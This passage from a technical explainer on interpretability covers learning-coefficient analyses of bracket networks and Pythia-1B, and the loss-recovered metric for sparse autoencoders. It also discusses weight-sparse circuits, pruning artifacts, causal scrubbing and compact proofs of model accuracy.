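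Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and more closing than opening brackets for most of their length. Both rules reject all of these strings, so training on them doesn't directly teach a network which rule to follow. The researchers added each kind to the training data in turn, measured the LLCs of 15 existing networks on the new data, and trained 100 new networks on it.

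| Training data | LLC of counting networks | LLC of nesting networks | Average accuracy of new networks on the test strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| With more almost nested strings | Almost unchanged | Rose substantially | 0.004 |
| With more almost equal strings | Fell slightly | Fell much more | 0.497 |

On the test strings, where the two rules disagree, a network that counts scores near 0 and one that checks nesting scores near 1. The almost nested strings worked as predicted, and all 100 new networks learned to count. The almost equal strings should have raised the LLC of the counting networks, but they lowered the LLC of both kinds of network, and lowered it more for the nesting networks. The shift towards nesting is therefore still consistent with internal model selection, but not for the expected reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data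 may have been too large for the linear approximation.

The same networks had different LLCs on different datasets, even though their weights, and therefore their algorithms, had not changed. An LLC depends on both the weights and the data distribution, so it cannot identify an algorithm by itself. Two unrelated algorithms can also have the same LLC, just as two models can have the same loss.

### Whether training follows the posterior

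Internal model selection is a result about Bayesian learning, but networks learn by gradient descent. The claim that gradient descent finds the solutions the posterior favours is only a hypothesis, as Wang and Murfet acknowledge. Levine calls this a central open question.

The bracket networks give some reason to doubt that the free-energy formula predicts which solution training finds. If two solutions have the same loss, the formula gives posterior odds of about n^Δλ, where Δλ is the difference between their LLCs. With a million training strings, a difference of 1 makes the solution with the lower LLC a million times as probable as the other. Yet some networks trained on the original data learned one rule and some learned the other, with counting about twice as common. For the formula to give odds of 2 to 1, the LLCs could differ by only about 0.05. The omitted terms could change these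 odds, but the mixture is easier to explain if chance early in training affects which rule a network learns.

The competition between circuits that Gibson and colleagues described is evidence for the same conclusion, since the circuit that developed faster could win even if the other would have reached a lower loss. The free energy depends only on the loss and geometry of the finished solutions, so it does not account for how fast each circuit develops. Patterning could also work by changing those speeds, since reweighting the data changes every gradient update as well as the LLCs.

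### A known circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues tested the connection between geometry and mechanism in a pretrained language model whose circuit they had identified separately. They used all 154 released training checkpoints of Pythia-1B, which has 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs). The task was to predict the next closing bracket in strings with four types of bracket. The finished model predicted the correct bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually also legal. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

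The researchers identified the circuit by intervention, without using geometric measurements. Its 26 components work in five stages, which encode the brackets, update a record of those still open, read off the type that must close next, convert this into a closing bracket and adjust the final prediction. To test this account, they removed the directions in the activations that carried the record of open brackets. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

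To measure the geometry, they perturbed one component's weights at a time and calculated the KL divergence between the original and the perturbed model's predictions. The trained weights are an exact minimum of this divergence, even if training could have reduced the model's ordinary loss further. They kept the perturbations small enough that the model's predictions barely changed. They also measured each component's causal effect by setting its output to zero and calculating the resulting KL divergence.

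Their main measure of geometry was the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which is the total curvature of the divergence across all directions in the component's weights. They computed the rank correlation between changes in this trace and changes in the component's causal effect from one checkpoint to the next, controlling for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median correlation over the 144 components was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of them. A subset of 33 components gave almost the same results on a second set of strings.

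Most of the 0.51 correlation between curvature and causal effect reflected a trend shared across the model, so it does not by itself show that curvature reveals when each component acquires its role. When the researchers replaced each component's causal effect with the median effect of all the components at each checkpoint, the correlation was still 0.50. With the effect of a randomly chosen other component, it was 0.26. Part of the association was specific to individual components, since for 82% of them, curvature was more strongly associated with the component's own effect than with a typical other component's.

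The shared trend is less surprising because a component's curvature also depends on the other components. Earlier components supply its input and later ones use its output, so both influence how a change in its weights affects the predictions. Ji and colleagues combined weights from different checkpoints and estimated that a component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the changes in its curvature, earlier components for 35%, and the rest of the model, mainly the later components, for 44%. A component's curvature can therefore rise even when its own weights have hardly changed.

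### Curvature, constrained directions and causal effect

Total curvature differs from the LLC because doubling the curvature in every constrained direction doubles the total but leaves the number of constrained directions, and thus the LLC, unchanged. Ji and colleagues also calculated an estimate closer to the LLC by raising nβ until each direction with enough curvature contributed about 1/2. They called this a count of constrained directions. Their third measure was the curvature of the divergence when a component's whole output is scaled up or down slightly. The table gives the median correlations for changes between adjacent checkpoints.

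| Measure | Own effect, all components | Median effect of the model | Own effect, circuit components | Own effect, other components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total curvature | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Curvature when scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The count is more specific to each component than total curvature, but it hardly tracks the components of the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that these components gain influence by having stronger effects along directions that are already constrained. A simple model shows how a weight's influence can grow without changing the LLC. Suppose the output is a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of sθ, where θ is a weight trained to equal 1 and s is a fixed positive number. The KL divergence is s²(θ − 1)²/2, so the LLC is 1/2 for every value of s.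 But setting θ to zero raises the divergence by s²/2, which is 0.005 nats when s = 0.1 and 50 nats when s = 10.

The third measure tracks causal effects best, but it is close to a small ablation, because it measures the effect of slightly weakening or strengthening the component's output. Controlling for it leaves almost no association between changes in total curvature and causal effect (0.07). The third measure's success is better evidence for a simple relation between small and large interventions on a component than for the idea that the volume of nearby weights reveals mechanisms.

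The LLC estimates also contained little beyond curvature. At the final checkpoint, an estimate from a carefully checked sampler ranked the components almost exactly as total curvature did, with a correlation of 0.997. This follows from the formula for one direction, which gives a contribution of about nβμ/(2γ) when nβμ is much smaller than γ. The sum is then proportional to the total curvature. At higher nβ, the count kept growing without levelling off, so the researchers could not get a definite LLC from it. The leading correction for a loss that is not a perfect parabola was typically only 0.03% of the estimate, even at the highest nβ where they measured it.

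Measurements of single components also missed redundancy. The eight heads in the first layer can partly replace one another, so removing all of them does far more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Changes in their summed curvature correlated with that sum (0.71), but not with the effect of removing the heads together (0.03). A measure of how pairs of components interact, which goes beyond ordinary curvature, did somewhat better, but the association was weak. On three new sets of strings, its median correlation with the interaction between ablations of the same pairs was 0.14 to 0.16 for pairs in the circuit and about 0.05 for other pairs.

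At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates and causal effects had a rank correlation of 0.64 across components on the bracket strings. The correlation was 0.16 for brackets in natural text, and slightly negative among the attention heads. When Ji and colleagues perturbed all the weights by the same absolute amount, instead of in proportion to their typical size, the correlation rose to 0.86 on the bracket strings and 0.56 in natural text. The true LLC doesn't depend on this choice of units, but the estimates did. The natural text contained only 177 suitable brackets, and the researchers had not identified the circuit there. The low correlation in natural text could therefore mean that the model handles brackets differently there, or that the choice of units obscured the relationship.

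## Testing an explanation by the loss it accounts for

When Ji and colleagues deleted the record of open brackets from Pythia-1B's activations, accuracy on closing brackets fell sharply, so the model needs that record to close brackets accurately. Such an experiment doesn't show how much of the model's performance a proposed mechanism explains. To measure that, researchers disable everything except the mechanism, or replace the mechanism with their description of it, and check how close the loss is to its usual value.

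### Loss recovered

The calculation needs three losses on the same text. L_model is the loss of the intact model, and L_ablated is the loss after an ablation of the part that the researcher wants to explain. L_explained is the loss when the explanation stands in for that part. Then

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_explained) / (L_ablated − L_model).

The result is 0 if the explanation does no better than the ablation and 1 (100%) if the model predicts as well as it did before.

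To test a circuit, a researcher measures the loss on a task with the model intact, then with all its components ablated, and finally with only the circuit's components restored. If the three losses are 0.1, 2.1 and 0.2 nats, the circuit recovers 1.9 of the 2.0 nats that ablation added, or 95%.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector x as the sum of a few directions, called features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used the version

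z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The matrix W_enc gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. W_dec multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its score and adds up the results. The vector b is learned. Training minimizes the difference between x̂ and x. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognizable concept, which individual neurons often do not. To calculate the loss recovered, they replace x with x̂ and run the remaining layers to get the prediction. To calculate L_ablated, they usually replace x with zeros.

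### From percentages to training compute

A high percentage of recovered loss can be misleading because ablation may increase the loss greatly. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3 nats per token and ablation raises it to 10. Recovering 99% of the 7-nat increase leaves a loss of 3.07 nats, and recovering 95% leaves 3.35.

One way to judge these losses is by the training compute a model would need to reach them. Suppose the loss floor is 1.8 nats and the excess above it falls as compute to the power −0.15. The intact model's excess is 1.2 nats. At a loss of 3.07 nats, the excess is 1.27 nats, or 1.058 times as large, and a model could reach it with 1.058^(−1/0.15), or 69%, of the intact model's compute.

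| Loss recovered | Loss (nats) | Compute needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 99.7% | 3.021 | 89% |
| 99% | 3.07 | 69% |
| 98.2% | 3.126 | 51% |
| 95% | 3.35 | 18% |
| 90% | 3.70 | 5% |

Gao and colleagues proposed this conversion and applied it to GPT-4. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from a layer five sixths of the way through the network. Replacing those activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but the resulting loss was what a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute would have reached.

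In the table, 98.2% corresponds to 51% of the compute, so the same percentage can correspond to different fractions of compute. If GPT-4's excess loss also followed an exponent of −0.15, cutting the compute to a tenth would raise the excess by 41%. For that rise to be only 1.8% of the ablation's effect, the ablation must have added about 23 times the model's excess loss, compared with about 6 times in the example. The more the ablation raises the loss, the smaller the fraction of compute a given percentage corresponds to.

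Scores in this range are still common. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports values between 0.982 and 0.997 for autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also measures loss recovered against zero ablation. With the losses in the example, 0.982 and 0.997 would correspond to 51% and 89% of the compute, but Gemma's real equivalents could be very different. There seems to be no published compute equivalent for a model newer than GPT-4.

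### High recovery without a good explanation

The Gemma autoencoders with these scores kept about 1,000 to 2,000 features active per token, although the model's activation vectors have only 2,304 dimensions. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active features approaches the number of dimensions.

Autoencoders with nearly equal scores can also differ in the quality of their features. One autoencoder trained on 5 million randomly chosen tokens recovered 0.995 of the loss, and another trained on 500 million recovered 0.997. But their measured rates of feature absorption were about 10% and 21%. Absorption happens when a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one already includes its information. For example, a feature for words that begin with "s" might stay inactive on "snake" because the snake feature already includes the first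 letter. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* concludes more generally that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

An autoencoder with an unlimited number of features could have a separate one for every activation vector. It would then recover 100% of the loss with one active feature per token and explain nothing. The measure ignores how complicated an explanation is. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) suggest a criterion that includes complexity. An explanation meets it if no small change would increase its log-accuracy minus its complexity.

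### Errors that cancel in the average

Even when the loss recovered is 100%, individual predictions can differ from the original model's. Suppose two contexts are equally common and each allows only two tokens. The model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 in one context and 0.2 in the other. With the explanation in place, these probabilities are swapped. The average loss is 0.916 nats in both cases, so the loss recovered is 100%. Yet the KL divergence from the original predictions to the new ones is 0.832 nats in each context. Because the divergence is never negative, errors cannot cancel when researchers average it over contexts.

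The loss recovered can exceed 100% if the explanation leaves out components that made predictions worse. In Pythia-160M, some heads favoured the wrong name early in training, so a circuit without them could have a lower loss on the name task than the full model. Explaining the model's behaviour includes explaining its mistakes, so a researcher should compare the circuit's predictions with the model's predictions instead of the correct answers.

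Averaging the loss over tokens also hides omissions in an explanation. Suppose ablation raises the average loss by 7 nats. An otherwise perfect explanation could omit a mechanism that lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in a thousand and still recover 99.97% of that increase.

Judging an explanation by how well it reconstructs activations has similar problems. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested transcoders, which use sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input, against simplified MLPs built from the original neurons. The transcoders' reconstruction error was between those of two of the neuron-based versions. But when the researchers used the replacements throughout a model, the transcoders changed its predictions substantially more, in KL divergence, than any neuron-based version did. How much an error affects predictions depends on its direction as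 well as its size, and small errors in several layers can add up.

### The kind of ablation, and components that compensate

The baseline affects the score even when the explanation stays the same. Suppose replacing activations with zeros raises the loss from 3 to 10 nats, and replacing them with their averages raises it only to 6. An explanation with a loss of 3.35 nats scores 95% relative to zero ablation but 88% relative to mean ablation. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the increase in loss in nats.

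For a circuit, the kind of ablation also affects the numerator, because the components outside the circuit stay ablated while the circuit runs. Setting their outputs to zero may give later components inputs far outside the usual range. Replacing them with their average outputs is less extreme, but it preserves the constant part of each output, so the circuit may still depend on components the ablation was meant to remove.

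The shares of the loss that different circuits account for need not add up to 100%, because of the hydra effect, in which other components make up for a missing one. Suppose two attention heads can each do the same job. Ablating both raises the loss from 3 to 5 nats, but ablating either one raises it only to 3.05. A circuit containing either head alone then recovers 97.5% of the loss, so two circuits with no heads in common can each account for nearly all of it.

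In some cases, a later head does little until an earlier one fails, and then takes over its role. The later head could also partly compensate for errors in a description of the earlier one, making the description look more accurate than it is. To prevent this, an experimenter can record the later head's output in the intact model and hold it at those values during the ablation. This isolates the earlier head's direct effect but excludes any effect it normally has through the later head.

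### Circuits compared at a fixed loss

Researchers can avoid the ablated baseline by fixing a target loss and finding the smallest circuit that reaches it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used this approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* to test whether they could train models that are easier to interpret. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

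The team wrote 20 tasks that require a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes (very small parts of the network, such as single neurons and attention channels) that reached a loss of 0.15 nats, at which the correct answer typically has a probability of about 86%. It deleted the other nodes by holding them at their average values over the training data.

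At any given task loss, the circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (an ordinary one, with nearly all its weights nonzero) that had comparable pretraining loss. The losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens were strongly correlated, about as strongly as those of dense models trained with different random seeds. Two models can therefore have similar losses, even token by token, while the pruning method finds much smaller circuits for a task in one than in the other. Training on more tokens lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

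The team studied a few circuits by hand. In the circuit that closes strings, an early MLP computes one signal that marks the position of the opening quotation mark and another that indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

This head's query, the signal it uses to search earlier positions, seemed constant. Fixing the query at a constant raised the loss over the whole training distribution by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. The constant therefore recovers 82% of the loss added by zeroing the query.

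Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over the context, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar capability. This successful prediction is stronger evidence for the explanation than a low task loss, because the researchers had not used these errors to find the circuit.

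Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, so the team does not expect them to match the most advanced models. They also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type. The effect was weaker on a second task. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

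### Circuits that pruning can create

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but on the third only some sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. Drori then tested whether the circuits show what the full models do.

One test was a nonsense task that required "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The nonsense task was harder than the genuine task of choosing between "he" and "she", which needed about 10 nodes, but pruning could still produce a behaviour that the model had no reason to learn. Choosing which nodes to delete is itself a kind of training, and thousands of nodes allow a great many choices. A commenter on the post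 noted that pruning can delete several important nodes whose effects cancel out.

Nodes could also play different roles in the pruned and original models. One was negative on female names in the pruned model and positive on male names in the original. In another circuit, a head spread its attention evenly over the text, but in the original model it attended strongly to the name.

The pruned models succeeded partly because a later step compensated for the missing nodes. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing the logits. Suppose ten nodes each raise the correct word's logit a little. If pruning removes nine of them along with most of the other activity, the rescaling can amplify the remaining node enough to make up for the other nine. When Drori held the scaling factors at the intact model's values, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same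 loss.

Drori acknowledges that these results mainly concern the pruning method, not weight-sparse training itself. Most of them come from zero ablation, which Drori chose because it usually gave smaller circuits than the original study's mean ablation. Drori suspects that mean ablation would have been more faithful, though it required about 100 nodes even for the pronoun task.

### Stricter tests

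Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests more of what an explanation claims. As Gao, Rajaram and their colleagues describe it, an explanation has to meet two conditions:

1. If it treats two values of a node as equivalent, exchanging them must not affect performance.
2. If it treats a node as irrelevant, replacing the node's value with one from any other input in the training distribution must not affect performance.

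In the string-closing circuit, for example, an experimenter could take two programs that both use double quotation marks and replace the signal for the type of quotation mark in one with the same signal from the other. The experimenter would also replace every supposedly irrelevant node with its value from a randomly chosen program. If the explanation is right, the loss should stay the same.

Random values are a harder test than averages. Suppose a supposedly irrelevant node is 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the others, and a neuron in the circuit activates whenever the node is above 0.5. If the node is fixed at its average of 0, it never activates the neuron, and the circuit may work well. Random values would activate the neuron half the time and expose the circuit's dependence on the node.

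Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their sparse circuits do not fully pass the test. The second condition alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation. To meet the first, they tried reducing each node to two values, "on" and "off", which worked for only some tasks. They defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should usually harm performance, so a circuit that still works is probably genuine. Drori's nonsense circuit is a reason to doubt this, at least when an algorithm has selected the nodes to minimize the loss.

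The commenter on Drori's post recommends ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit. An explanation that works only because the effects of ablating certain nodes cancel out would then fail when only some of those nodes are ablated. An adversary that could choose different nodes for each input could also break correct explanations by exploiting noise in particular inputs, so the commenter's team makes it choose one set for a whole batch.

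Even a test with strict interventions can miss errors if it reports only an average loss. Researchers should also compare the explanation's predictions with the model's on individual inputs, including unusual ones. Drori did this for prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be the pronoun for the first name. The two names always had opposite genders during pruning, so a circuit could predict the right pronoun from the first name's gender or from the opposite of the second's.

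Of 100 pruning runs on one model, 77 reached the target loss. On prompts where both names had the same gender, many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero, while the full model's average was 0.81. Those circuits matched the model on the original prompts but must have used a different rule. Holding the scaling factors fixed improved performance on the new prompts for this model's circuits but worsened it for a smaller model's circuits.

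### From an explanation to a guarantee

Experiments can test only a sample of the possible inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy over all inputs. They trained 151 networks, each with one attention head, no MLP and a different random seed, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could also run them all to calculate the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

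Each proof combines a mathematical argument with a calculation. The argument shows that, for any weights, the calculation's result cannot exceed the network's true accuracy. Running the calculation on a particular network's weights therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for that network's accuracy. The proof's length is measured by the number of arithmetic operations, and a good explanation should make the proof shorter.

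The networks solve the task by attending most to the largest number and copying it. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so in the sequence 7, 10, 7, 7 the 10 receives about 93% of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

A first shortcut uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. A sequence can be simplified by keeping its largest number, its last number and one other number, and filling the remaining places with copies of these. If the network is correct on all such simplified sequences, it must also be correct on the original. The proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, which can be chosen in at most 64³, or 262,144, ways.

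Shorter proofs don't go through even these combinations. They calculate the effects of different parts of the network separately and assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this worst-case assumption to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the values that harm performance most.

The team tested 102 proof strategies on every network: the exhaustive check, the proof with three numbers, and 100 variants of the shorter proofs. The table gives averages for four of them. The last column gives an estimate of how many numbers it would still take to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation were correct.

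| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive check | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| At most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Shorter proof | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Shorter proof without the averaging step | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The second proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than the exhaustive check, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points weaker. The shorter proof reduces the number of operations by only a further factor of 16, and its guarantee is much weaker.

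The averaging step in the last two rows shows how knowing a network's structure can tighten a bound. Suppose one part of the network contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0, but a proof that bounds the parts separately adds their minimums, 0 and −10, and gets a lower bound of −10. If the explanation shows that the second part depends almost entirely on y, the proof can move the second part's average for each y into the first part before taking the minimums, which raises the bound to 0.

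The bounds also provide a way to judge explanations. Some of the shorter proofs simplify the attention scores to a single pattern that depends only on the size of the number. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds were stronger for networks that fitted this pattern more closely. The relation was clearest for one proof strategy, where closeness of fit explained 41% of the variation in the bounds. An incorrect or incomplete explanation may therefore lead to a weak bound, but the bound will still be true.

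### Unexplained errors and larger models

The main obstacle is that unexplained errors accumulate. Suppose 100 parts of a network can each shift a logit by up to 0.01 in a way that nobody understands. If their directions are random, the shifts typically add up to about 0.1. A proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives a total of 1. Later layers can amplify this difference.

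Gross and colleagues encountered this problem even with one attention head. Its scores come from multiplying several matrices, and the product is very close to a single simple pattern. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the resulting accuracy guarantee was useless. Multiplying the matrices first gives a much better bound, but it takes more computation and doesn't explain why the errors remain small.

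They also failed to shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, because they did not understand how the network copies 64 numbers through vectors of only 32 dimensions. Language models have many layers, MLPs and normalization steps, which the main experiment did not include. The researchers did extend their method to 604 further networks with different sequence lengths, and they note that bounding the log loss instead of accuracy would take only a little work.

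It isn't clear what a proof should cover for natural text. A guarantee about average performance needs an exact definition of the input distribution, and nobody has one for all the text a model might encounter. A fixed set of documents is exactly defined, but running the model on it already gives the exact loss, so a proof could at best save computation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi later compared compact proofs with clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, and judged them promising because they take many qualities of a good explanation into account. (Jaburi had contributed to one of Gross and colleagues' proofs.) They also describe a case in which proofs might help. Two teams studying the same algorithmic task gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but Wu and colleagues (2024) observed that the proposed mechanisms were inconsistent. If one explanation led to a stronger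 guarantee with a proof of the same length, that would be a reason to prefer it.

There still seem to be no compact proofs for networks close to the size of a language model. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that assume unexplained errors combine in a typical way. In the example with 100 parts, such an estimate would allow for a shift of about 0.1 instead of 1. It could be much more informative for a large model, but it would be wrong if the errors were correlated.
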